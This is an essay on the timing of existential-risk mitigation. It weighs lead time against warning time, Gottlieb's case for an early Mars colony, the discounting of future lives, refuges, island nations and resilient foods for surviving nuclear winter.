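# Must existential risk mitigation begin before a threat is imminent?

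## The question, and why reacting may come too late

Existential risk mitigation aims to reduce the chance that humanity dies out or loses its long-term future in some other irreversible way. It includes searching for dangerous asteroids, storing food, restricting some kinds of research, and studying what might go wrong. Much of it concerns disasters that nobody expects this decade, so a government could pay for the work now or keep the money until a particular threat is near. By then it would know which threat it faces and would probably have better tools, but it might have too little time to use them.

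An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in nearly this way in *Existential Risks* (2002) and distinguished such risks from disasters that are worldwide but endurable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable, and so would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom also counts as existential a collapse that some people survive but humanity never recovers from.

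A threat is imminent once people have recognised it and expect it to strike soon. Warning time is the time from when people recognise that a threat is near until it strikes. Lead time is the time from the decision to take a protective measure until the measure works.

These terms fit a storm better than they fit some other dangers. James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, worries that people who treat catastrophes as single events that either happen or don't will neglect the processes that lead up to them and keep changing their probability. For example, people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this was warming the planet. It is hard to name the day on which climate change became "near", so warning time is at best a rough notion for slow processes like this.

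Protective measures also differ in the stage at which they act. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort them into three layers in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response stops it from growing to global scale, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Police work that stops the group beforehand would be prevention, quarantine in the first weeks would be response, and a remote settlement with years of stored food would be resilience. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure. The paper rightly says that people necessarily do prevention in advance, but this means in advance of the catastrophe, and a preventive measure can still come after the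 warning.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom made his case against reacting in a few sentences in 2002 and expanded it a little in 2013. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Societies learn to manage dangers mostly through failures. Something goes wrong, people limit the damage, and then they change things so that it is less likely to happen again.
2. Learning of this kind needs survivors who are able to make the change.
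3. An existential catastrophe leaves no survivors, or survivors who cannot undo the loss.
4. So a reactive approach cannot work for existential risks. Societies have to anticipate them and get the precautions right the first time.

The historical claim about how societies learn is plausible. Bostrom lists the dangers that shaped human attitudes to risk, from wild animals and poisonous food to Chernobyl, influenza and the two world wars, and all are of kinds that have recurred many times. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, said much the same in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020): humanity mostly learns through trial and error. In his view, COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat, or even comparable to the plague or the 1918 flu, and yet people fumbled the response. If people handle a familiar kind of danger that badly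 after centuries of practice, it would be odd to expect them to do better with one they have never faced.

Burton borrows a distinction from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Organisms learn by trial and error, but they also "learn to learn", forming habits that they apply to whole classes of problems. Burton thinks that existential risk rules out both kinds of learning. This seems too strong, because some experience does carry over. Bostrom wrote that the measures against limited epidemics, such as monitoring, drug stockpiles and rehearsed quarantines, would also reduce the risk of an existential pandemic, and people acquired those habits from ordinary outbreaks. But people cannot learn from ordinary outbreaks whether the habits are good enough for the extreme case.

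A larger problem with the step to the conclusion is that "reacting" has two meanings. It can mean learning from a catastrophe after it has happened, which the premises do rule out. But it can also mean waiting until a threat is visibly close and then acting before it causes a catastrophe. If the warning came thirty years ahead and the remedy took five, a government could wait for the warning and still act in time, and nothing in the four steps implies otherwise. The conclusion that work must start before a threat is imminent therefore needs a further premise about time.

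### Lead time against warning time

Write L for the lead time of a measure and W for the warning time of the threat. Then waiting for the warning fails when

L > W

The formula is this report's own simplification and does not come from Bostrom, but it supplies the premise his argument lacks. For example, a town on a low coast might need ten years to build a sea wall, while forecasters can see a great storm coming only five days ahead. If the town council waits for the forecast before ordering the wall, the wall will be finished ten years minus five days after the storm arrives. More money or determination in those five days would hardly help.

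The same five-day forecast leaves enough time to fill sandbags and move people inland. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends on the measure, so it makes little sense to ask whether the storm itself requires early action. The answer can also differ between parts of the same defence. A barrier with movable gates may take a decade to build and a few hours to close, so the council must build it long before a storm is forecast but can safely wait for a forecast before closing the gates.

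The council can also shorten the lead time and lengthen the warning time. If it draws up the plans, buys the land and settles the lawsuits in advance, it may cut the lead time from ten years to six. It could then finish the wall in time if it had eight years' notice, though not if it had only five days'. Better forecasting would lengthen the warning time. Both kinds of work are done early, and they usually cost much less than the wall.

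The formula makes waiting look safer than it is, because lead time starts only once a decision is made, and decisions are slow. If the council spends two of its eight years of notice arguing over whether the forecast is right, only six remain for building. On the other hand, a half-finished wall may still keep out some of the water, so waiting may do less harm than the formula implies. In practice, planners rarely know L or W beforehand, especially for a technology that does not exist yet, so they have to judge how likely L is to exceed W.

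Even where waiting for the warning would clearly fail, the work may not have to begin today. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a storm big enough to flood the town. If building starts now, the chance of a flood before the wall is finished is about 10 per cent. If the council delays the start by five years, the chance is about 14 per cent. In return for the extra risk, the council may get something useful, perhaps a better design or money for a hospital. The inequality shows that the council cannot leave the wall until the forecast, but not how much delay before then is too much.

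### Would humanity recover anyway?

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, rejects the premise that nobody will be left to learn. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he writes that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate all of humanity, and that they can recover from the errors that come with the normal advance of science. Writing for the institute a year earlier, he called the loss of a substantial portion of humanity much more likely than the loss of everyone. On this view, humanity could survive nearly every realistic disaster and learn from it, though with terrible losses, and Bostrom's case against reacting applies to almost none of them.

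Fuller follows Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, who asked how to rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Fuller adds an analogy from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Countries that industrialised late could do it faster, because they learned from the countries ahead of them without having to go through the same steps. Fuller suggests that the survivors of a catastrophe would have a similar advantage over the world before it.

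Bostrom can accept a fair amount of this. Partial disasters are surely more likely than total ones, but that doesn't show how likely total ones are, and a risk can be much smaller than another and still be far too large. A partial disaster could also become total. Bostrom mentions several ways a collapse could become permanent: the loss of a resource that recovery depends on, an irreversible decline of the gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and can't be erased. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly write that a catastrophe causes extinction if it kills everybody or prevents a long-term recovery.

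Fuller offers little evidence that humans lack the power to destroy themselves, and his claim is about the present, while the dangers that trouble Bostrom most come from technologies that people may build later. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that might contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether it does has reason to stay out. The long record of human recoveries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if people had failed to recover, nobody would be around to consult the record. The analogy with late industrialisers seems to me the weakest part of Fuller's case. Those countries had richer neighbours to sell them machines and train their engineers, whereas survivors of a global collapse would have to learn from libraries and ruins.

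Fuller, surprisingly, agrees with Bostrom about when to start. In the IEET essay, he reports Kahn's advice to develop now the technologies that people would need the day after Doomsday. A communications network that can survive a nuclear war, for example, takes many years to develop, so work on it has to begin well before the war. Fuller and Bostrom differ over which layer to fund, and Fuller has a good political point here. Preparations for rebuilding may be easier to win support for than disarmament, and they can be useful even if the disaster never comes (he credits the Cold War with the internet). But nobody has to choose only one layer, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

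### When a smaller disaster comes first

A catastrophe that humanity survives would at least be a warning shot, a smaller disaster that shows a larger one is possible. The argument against waiting to react is weaker where warning shots are likely, because people can learn from the smaller disaster before the larger one. Bostrom notes that impacts by smaller meteors help researchers estimate the probability of a species-destroying one, but adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. In 2013 he allowed that a major catastrophe short of extinction might one day spur people to act, and called this the worst possible way to concentrate minds.

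Relying on such a disaster is a gamble, because it has to be bad enough to persuade people, mild enough to leave them able to act, and early enough for them to finish preparing before the real catastrophe. It also has to resemble that catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI disaster would fall short here, because a clear one would almost necessarily involve a much less capable system than the one to fear. That forecast is contestable and covers only one technology. A crude accident could still teach people something about how such systems fail, even if it left them unprepared for a more capable one.

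### Prudent, better than waiting, or obligatory

Even if Bostrom is right that some measures need more lead time than any likely warning would give, this does not settle which work to start or how much to spend on it. He warns that politicians could use speculative threats as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or cuts to civil liberties, and he thinks this could easily increase existential risk. In 2002 he himself argued for pre-emptive force against states that develop a dangerous technology, which shows how drastic early action can be. He suggests that the most cost-effective step for now may be a more modest one, funding analysis of the risks and possible remedies.

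People who argue for early work often fail to distinguish three claims: that it is prudent, that it is worth more than the same work done later, and that it is obligatory. Building the sea wall early, for example, is prudent if the expected flood damage exceeds the cost, including what else the town could do with the money. But starting in five years might still be better than starting this year, because concrete may be cheaper by then and engineers may know more about the currents. Even if this year is best, it takes a separate argument to show that present taxpayers owe the wall to anybody, or that they, rather than the province or their children, owe it.

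Bostrom's best-known calculation gives a powerful reason to reduce existential risk, if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the work should start early. He assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. But if humanity survives to 2050, an equal reduction in the risk that remains then would be worth almost exactly as much. To show that early work is worth more, one has to show that it reduces the risk by a larger amount, or that the catastrophe might happen before the later work is done.

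The future's large value does not amount to a duty to protect it, either. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), which criticises this whole way of thinking, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp rightly list the "overwhelming moral obligation" to avoid existential catastrophe separately from the claim that failing to realise humanity's potential value would be such a catastrophe. A person can agree that losing the future would be an immense loss and still ask why she has a duty to prevent it. Bostrom explains that this kind of safety is undersupplied because each country that provides it captures only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain have not been born. That accounts for the neglect but does not establish who ought to remedy it.

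In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb defends colonising Mars against the charge that it would be wrong. He treats what it would take to show that humanity must do so as a further question. He returned to space settlement in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022). Settlement is a hard test for any rule about when mitigation must begin, because few protective measures have a longer lead time than a colony that can survive without Earth.

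## Leaving Earth after an asteroid has been found

Gottlieb's 2022 paper centres on an example in which astronomers unexpectedly find an asteroid that will hit Earth in three years and destroy all life here. The major states try to deflect it and, in case that fails, also start to build a large, self-sufficient colony on Mars. Gottlieb expects that people would work hard but thinks they would be much too late. He wants them to have settled Mars fully before any asteroid strikes.

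He wants a colony because it would divide humanity into independent pockets. Two pockets are independent, in his sense, if a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in the other. His argument has three premises:

1. An event causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation only if it reaches every pocket of humanity.
2. If the pockets are independent, an event is far less likely to reach them all.
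3. Settling space would make the pockets independent.

It follows that settling space would make extinction or collapse far less likely. If two pockets of humanity each had a 10 per cent chance of dying out in some period, and those chances were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. The argument suits asteroids well, because one that ruined Earth would leave Mars untouched. The third premise is more doubtful for other threats.

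### A century of work and three years of warning

A colony protects humanity only once it can live without supplies from Earth. Gottlieb adds that it must not be on the edge of collapse, so he assumes a population of one million. He also cites a study that puts the minimum at just 110 people, though its author admits that infertility, inbreeding or a bad accident could wipe out such a small group. In his 2019 paper, Gottlieb used an estimate of 5,000.

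To find the lead time, he looks only at food, using a model by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida of how a million people on Mars could feed themselves. They drew on a plan of Elon Musk's, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*. About 12 people land first, and ships with 100 to 200 passengers follow at every launch opportunity, roughly every 26 months. *How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People*, on Space.com, gives totals of about 6,900 crewed ships and a million immigrants over a century, with some 340,000 births on Mars. The colonists would eat wheat, corn, sweet potatoes, crickets and lab-grown chicken, and would need about 9,000 miles of tunnels to produce this food.

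Gottlieb calls the resulting hundred years a lower bound. The journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2019), announced that the colony could feed itself "within 100 years", which sounds more like an upper bound. It is probably best to read the century as the time the work takes if the ships, tunnels and crickets are all ready on schedule. Gottlieb's reading is safer for planners because, as he points out, people must first develop a ship that can carry them to Mars safely.

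With a lead time of a hundred years and a warning of three, the colony would be ready 97 years after the impact. Extra money would not shorten the delay by much. There would be one launch window in those three years, or two if the first came within ten months of the discovery. By Cannon and Britt's totals, about 150 ships would carry about 21,700 people in an average window of a hundred-year programme. If the states could match that pace immediately, they might get 43,000 people off Earth in two windows. Those people would land on a planet without farms, and nobody could send them more food.

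In 2019 Gottlieb imagined ten years of warning and thought that a colony would take decades, so it would come too late. He compared waiting for the asteroid to buying health insurance only when death is imminent. The comparison is loose, because insurance can cover its holder almost at once, while a colony protects nobody for decades. This delay strengthens the case for starting early, but it also means that people would pay for decades before getting any protection.

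The target of a million settlers matters more than Gottlieb allows. He considers the objection that half a million would be enough, and replies that halving the target would save little time because the first half million would probably take much longer to settle than the second. But a colony of 5,000 might feed itself long before a colony of a million could. If that took thirty years, three years of warning would still be far too short, but states that would have forty years of warning could wait until the asteroid was found and still finish in time.

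### The dates that SpaceX gave in 2026

Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, hopes to build much faster than this. On 8 February 2026 he posted that the company had turned to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, according to Entrepreneur's *SpaceX Wants to Build a City on the Moon in 10 Years* (2026). He thought this possible in less than ten years, whereas Mars would take more than twenty. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, so his engineers could learn from their mistakes sooner there. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* reports that work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years. It also describes a White House order of December 2025 that calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and to set up the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030.

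*Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that in July Musk went further and said he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted that the figure was rather outrageous, given that only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon.

SpaceX was more cautious with its investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 20 May before selling shares to the public, ties part of Musk's pay to a permanent Mars colony of at least one million inhabitants. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* quotes the prospectus's warning that life on a single planet exposes humanity to existential threats. But SpaceX gave no timetable for the colony, according to Antena 3's *Elon Musk ar putea primi 1 miliard de acțiuni SpaceX*. It aimed to send cargo without a crew from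 2028, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance that it would send people to Mars by 2030 at less than 20 per cent. CNA's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* reports that SpaceX also warned, in an excerpt Reuters saw in April, that its plans for the Moon and Mars relied on unproven technologies.

Musk has missed such dates before. In 2020 he was confident that SpaceX could land people on Mars by 2026, according to Dagens' *Musk pivots from Mars to the Moon in SpaceX's latest vision*. LatestLY's *Inside Musk's SpaceX IPO Prospectus* points out that in May 2026 nobody could yet carry anyone there. Even if he is right this time, ten years for the Moon and twenty for Mars are still far longer than three years, and a city that needs regular deliveries from Earth would not survive long after they stopped.

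### What haste could do

Gottlieb also fears that a hurried colony might suffer from what he calls "sloppy implementation." People who attempt an enormous project under duress make more mistakes, and they may be unable to correct them afterwards. He thinks such mistakes could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger known as a suffering risk.

Haste could cause mistakes. Nobody knows, for example, whether people can reliably have children on Mars, where gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's. In 2019 Gottlieb suggested that if they can't, colonists could use orbiting centres that spin to imitate Earth's gravity. Given decades, engineers could study the problem and build such a centre before sending families, but if they had only three years, they would have to send families without knowing whether they could reliably have children there.

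The step from mistakes to astronomical suffering is much less clear. A botched colony would probably die out, and the deaths of some thousands of settlers would be dreadful but not astronomical. For suffering on that scale, the colony would have to survive and grow while keeping a terrible feature from its early years. That feature seems more likely to be a bad government than faulty equipment. Whoever controls the air supply can control the settlers, who might find it hard to take back powers they granted in an emergency.

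Gottlieb treats bad government as a danger that does not depend on haste. A totalitarian party that wants to rule forever has reason to plan far ahead and can force people to do the work, so it might settle space early and efficiently but make the settlers miserable. Starting early therefore does not guarantee a good colony. But if everyone on Earth will otherwise die, even a late, hurried attempt with a small chance of success may be worth making.

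### How people count lives a century away

If work on a colony must begin a century ahead, the people who pay for it will not be the ones it saves. Gottlieb doubts that voters in democracies would agree to this, because they discount: they count a benefit for less because it comes later. The usual formula is

PV = FV / (1 + r)^t

where FV is the size of the future benefit, r is the yearly discount rate, t is the number of years, and PV is what the benefit counts for today. At a rate of 5 per cent, 100 units of well-being a century from now count for 100 / 1.05^100, or about 0.76 of a unit. A death in 75 years counts for 2.58 per cent of a death today.

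Gottlieb thinks it is almost certainly indefensible to discount well-being merely because it is distant in time. He repeats an example from Cowen and Parfit in which discounting justifies somebody's death from cancer at 25 because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. But his prediction depends on what people do, whether or not they can defend it.

He uses surveys for this. In 1992 Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked people by telephone to choose between a programme that would save some lives now and one that would save many more later. Respondents would give up 45 lives a hundred years from now to save one life today. Johannesson and Johansson found ratios as high as 243 to 1 over a similar period.

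In 2003, Frederick found a ratio of only 3.2 to 1 when he asked people to supply the number of future lives that would make the two programmes equally good. He explains the gap by a hint in the older question, which gave people the numbers instead of asking for them. When people see a few lives now set against many lives later, they may infer that there is some reason to discount the later ones, since the question would otherwise be pointless.

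The method makes a large difference. Over a hundred years, a ratio of 45 to 1 amounts to a discount rate of about 3.9 per cent a year, and 3.2 to 1 to only about 1.2 per cent. Gottlieb replies that people who discount a little still discount. That is true, but a weaker bias would be easier to overcome. He adds that people may care less about future generations because they are strangers, and that Frederick was only measuring preferences about time. This second reply is not very convincing, because if people cared much less about future strangers than about present ones, for whatever reason, this should have shown up in Frederick's ratio too.

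Besides discounting, a Mars colony looks like a poor investment because the catastrophe it guards against probably won't happen. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, saving eight billion people a century from now still counts for as much as saving 61 million today. But *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes together at no more than about one in a million per year. At that risk, a year of complete protection a century from now would count for at most about 61 present lives with discounting, or 8,000 without it. Even 8,000 lives is hardly an obvious reason to build 6,900 ships. Voters may turn down the colony out of impatience or because the risk is low.

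### Why Gottlieb expects action only under duress

Gottlieb thinks the Apollo programme shows how frightened a democracy must be to carry out a huge project in space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in 1961, and Americans feared for their military power as well as their pride. NASA's share of federal spending reached 4.4 per cent in 1966. Interest faded after the Moon landing in 1969. In a 1972 survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought the country was spending too much on space, and by 2018 NASA's share had fallen to 0.5 per cent.

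Gottlieb infers that states will probably build a large colony only when a threat is imminent, which is when they are most likely to build it badly. One race between two superpowers is weak evidence for such a general claim. SpaceX is at least a partial exception, since Musk turned to settling space without an imminent asteroid threat. But Gottlieb's claim concerns democratic states, and he expects commercial projects to stop well short of a colony. A company could mine helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, from a small outpost on the Moon, but it would have no business reason to turn the outpost into a city that could survive without Earth.

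To make states act earlier, Gottlieb borrows two proposals from John and MacAskill. One is a "futures assembly", an advisory body modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose only task would be to represent future generations. Its members would not have to win elections or raise money. The other, more radical, is to give future generations their own legislative house, so that a bill might need the consent of both houses to become law. Gottlieb doesn't think longer terms of office would be enough, because politicians and voters would keep their biases. But members of a futures assembly would presumably have the same biases, so much depends on whether their mandate can overcome those biases. They might also take the future seriously and still decide against settling Mars.

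### Would colonies bring war?

Phil Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, argues in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that colonising space could make the annihilation of humanity more probable. The argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of war. Settlers on distant worlds would grow apart in biology, language and morals. Some would be violent, others would be unable to trust them, and everyone would have a reason to strike first. Space would be too vast for a common government to keep the peace. Torres therefore calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), which is the opposite of Gottlieb's advice about timing.

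In his published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) agrees that suffering risks belong in the debate but finds this picture of war unpersuasive. His best point is that Torres lumps very different colonies together. A signal takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach the nearer stars, and millions of years to reach other galaxies. Only the longest delays would cut settlers off from each other in the way Torres fears, so Torres's argument gives little reason to oppose a town on Mars. Cirkovic also expects future technology to make people on Earth just as diverse, and there they would live within easy reach of their enemies.

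He is less convincing when he argues that our distant descendants will have left aggression behind along with their biology, because Hobbes's argument also applies to peaceful people who fear each other and have no common ruler. And in 2019 Gottlieb defended settling Mars partly as a stepping stone to better homes further away, where Torres's worry would apply more strongly.

Cirkovic warns that humanity will inevitably go extinct if it never leaves Earth. That may well be true, but it is no reason to hurry. He gives the traditional estimate of the risk of extinction by a large asteroid as about one in a hundred million per year. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would carry only about a one in 100,000 chance of extinction by asteroid. Any reason to hurry has to come from other dangers, and then it matters whether those dangers would also reach people living beyond Earth.

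### Is Mars the right place to hide?

The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that settling Mars would be wrong because it would damage an object of scientific interest, and he doubts that human survival justifies doing so. He argues that people would take war and environmental destruction with them. He also thinks some people might have survived even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, because humans, unlike dinosaurs, can keep warm with blankets.

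Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars. Distance would also help against a pandemic, since the long voyage would act as a quarantine. He concedes that a misaligned superintelligent AI might reach both planets, but says that a colony would still remove the risk from threats confined to Earth. This is right, though it leaves open how large that risk is. Suppose humanity faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction, 4 percentage points of which came from threats that would also reach Mars. A colony that was sure to work would cut the risk to 4 per cent. A colony with a 30 per cent chance of working, which Gottlieb offers as a conservative estimate, would cut it only to 8.2 per cent.

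Gottlieb also sketches a possible argument that settlement is a duty: humanity must ensure its long-term survival, so it must undertake the feasible projects that make survival most likely, and settling Mars is one of them. He admits that the last step requires fully comparing the costs and benefits of settlement with those of other measures, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, which he has not done.

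Refuges on Earth could easily be a better investment than a city on Mars. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, whom Gottlieb quotes, think that refuges in space are unlikely to be worth their cost if the only goal is to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, because refuges on Earth are so much cheaper. Gottlieb replies that shelters on Earth would not protect anyone from the largest asteroids, and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had by 2018 cut the cost of reaching low Earth orbit by a factor of twenty, to $2,720 per kilogram. But launches are only part of the cost of a Martian city, which would also need tunnels. The largest asteroids are also a rare danger, so a government that wanted protection from wars and pandemics as well could build many shelters on Earth for the price of one Martian city.

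## Shelters and food reserves: surviving and recovering

A refuge on Earth costs far less than a city on Mars, but a government could also spend the money on stopping the catastrophe, and then nobody would need a refuge. On the other hand, if people could count on surviving and rebuilding, it might look safe to leave prevention until a threat was close. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare these options by giving each of their three layers a probability of failure in some period: c for prevention, g for response once prevention has failed, and e for resilience once both have failed. The probability of extinction from a given threat is then

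p = c × g × e

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication does not require the three layers to be independent.

If c is 20 per cent, g is 25 per cent and e is 10 per cent, then p is 0.5 per cent. Halving any one factor would reduce p to 0.25 per cent, whether police halved c, doctors halved g or shelter-builders halved e. Subtracting five percentage points from a single factor, however, would reduce p to 0.375 per cent for c, 0.4 per cent for g and 0.25 per cent for e. Planners should therefore ask which probability they can halve the most times with a given budget.

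Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would usually fund all three layers rather than only the cheapest, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $100 million and the second costs another $300 million. With $300 million, a government could halve each factor once and cut p to an eighth of what it was. If it spent everything on one layer, it would get one halving and part of another. With only $100 million, it would have no reason to spread the money, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large. They would also skip a layer where money achieves nothing. A large asteroid does global damage almost as soon as it lands, so g is close to 1, and they would pay for deflection and secure food instead.

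They admit that the model leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, traffic restrictions might slow a pandemic but also slow research on a treatment. Prevention may also change which attacks get through. If the police mostly catch clumsy terrorists, the attacks that still happen will be worse on average, so halving c will not quite halve p.

### Who needs a bunker?

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) argues that a refuge is useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not. He reviews more than a dozen proposed catastrophes and finds few that meet the last two conditions.

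Some catastrophes are "overkill", or too destructive for a refuge to help. A hostile AI or an alien invader could presumably destroy a bunker too, and self-replicating nanomachines that consumed the biosphere would leave survivors nothing to return to. Earthquakes and hurricanes are "underkill", since most of the world would carry on without help from people in a refuge. Climate change and nearby supernovae could damage the environment for so long that a refuge would not solve the problem.

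Beckstead finds only two cases in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. He doubts both, since the disease would have to reach more than 100 peoples who have little or no contact with the rest of the world, and nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb.

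Those peoples are already a kind of refuge, as are some bunkers and submarines. Switzerland reportedly has enough communal bunkers for its whole population, with four and a half months of food. An American nuclear submarine carries over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. A new refuge would add only what these lack, mainly the ability to last longer.

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) describe an ideal refuge that is completely cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. It would make its own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and would need seeds, tools, a library and enough people to found a new population. An underground refuge would also have to get rid of its waste heat through groundwater or ice.

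Some of those people would have to live there all the time, because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come. This requirement rules out waiting more clearly than any other. Beckstead points out that once missiles are on their way, people may not have time to get into existing bunkers, let alone build new ones.

Beckstead accepts that a refuge might help after a social collapse. Its people would have only a tiny share of the world's food, tools and skills, but they would have them in one place and already know how to work together, while other survivors might be scattered. That seems an advantage, though a well-organised farming district might have it too. Beckstead guesses, without defending the view in detail, that money would do more good in biosecurity, nuclear security, and the general supply of food and useful skills.

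### Islands

Islands could serve as refuges that are already populated. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states by how well they might preserve humanity in a catastrophic pandemic. COVID-19 then provided a mild test of the idea. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 works on where people might best withstand a global catastrophe, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) report about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal, while the others had 167 more per 100,000. Many of the places that tried were islands, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from that of geography.

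Places with land borders can also serve as refuges from disease. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study that treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. Both became refuges after the virus had appeared, when it would have been too late to build a bunker. But they already needed a government able to control movement and keep the economy going. Even that would not have been enough against a disease with a long incubation period, which could cross the border before anyone knew it existed.

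Nuclear winter is a harder test. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities send smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, so it blocks sunlight for several years. Boyd and Wilson used an existing model of crop losses after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Of the 38 island nations they checked, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still produce 2,200 kilocalories a day for each inhabitant. In the preliminary figures, some of which they later revised, Australia could feed another 85 million people. They regard this amount of soot as close to the worst case, and nuclear winter itself remains controversial.

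New Zealand would probably run short of diesel before it ran short of food. When Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2022, the country imported all its refined fuel and had recently closed its only refinery. Lorries carried almost all its food, and only 1.2 per cent of its vehicles were electric. It also bought many spare parts abroad and flew in experts to repair important machines. If ships stopped coming, farmers in the south could have plenty of milk but no way to get it to Auckland. Boyd and Wilson fear that the country could slide back to something like 18th-century agriculture.

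Their list of possible preparations includes stocks of cold-resistant seed and critical spare parts, farm machinery that can run on biodiesel or electricity, a plan for rationing fuel, and ships for regional trade. Some of these take years to prepare. A ministry could write a rationing plan much faster, but would find it hard to do so in the week after a nuclear war.

Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is safe from every disaster. Protection against one may increase the danger from another. Remoteness keeps out a virus, but it also makes it harder for help to arrive when the power grid fails. Heavy industry can be converted to make food in a year with little sunlight, but it depends on electronics that a cyberattack would disable. Jehn and colleagues rank Australia first overall, but caution that a small group of researchers wrote many of the relevant papers and looked mainly at Australia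 and New Zealand. Australia's alliance with the United States might also make it a target.

### Food without normal sunlight

Most people will not be on a favoured island, and Australia could not feed all of them. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* rejects storing several years' food for everyone as too expensive. Building up these reserves would also take many years, and taking so much food off the market would make present malnutrition worse.

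Researchers including David Denkenberger, one of Baum's co-authors on refuges, have looked instead for "resilient foods" that people could produce after the disaster with little sunlight or industry. Seaweed grows fast and needs little technology, and mushrooms grow on wood. Bacteria fed on methane make edible protein, and people can press protein out of leaves. Jehn and colleagues add that paper mills and breweries could switch to making food, and that farmers could slaughter livestock and give people the grain the animals would have eaten.

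After a nuclear war, grain stores, livestock and fish would keep many people alive for some time, so new food has to arrive before those run out. Suppose the stores would last eight months and a protein factory takes two years to design and build. If engineers began on the day of the war, they would be sixteen months late. If they had already finished the designs and tested a fast way of building, they might need only six months, and could wait until the war to start construction. As with the sea wall, only the cheap preparatory work has to be done early.

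Some of that work is basic research. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screens leaf protein concentrate from red maples for toxins. It would be unwise to leave such screening until people are starving. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets made from such foods. Farmers would also need advice. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* notes that a fall of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, New Zealand, by about 40 days, and that grain further south might not ripen.

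Resilient foods would not help against a threat that kills people directly, and some depend on things that a catastrophe might destroy. Protein factories, for example, need electricity. In case electricity is lost, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* recommends research on seaweed, leaf protein made in villages, hand tools, and engines that run on wood gas. It also recommends backup communications so that people can learn how to make these foods. People would need water even more urgently than food, and Jehn and colleagues cite a finding that nuclear winter could freeze and damage most water systems north of 25° latitude, an area that includes Europe and nearly all of the United States.

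### Would a collapsed civilisation recover?

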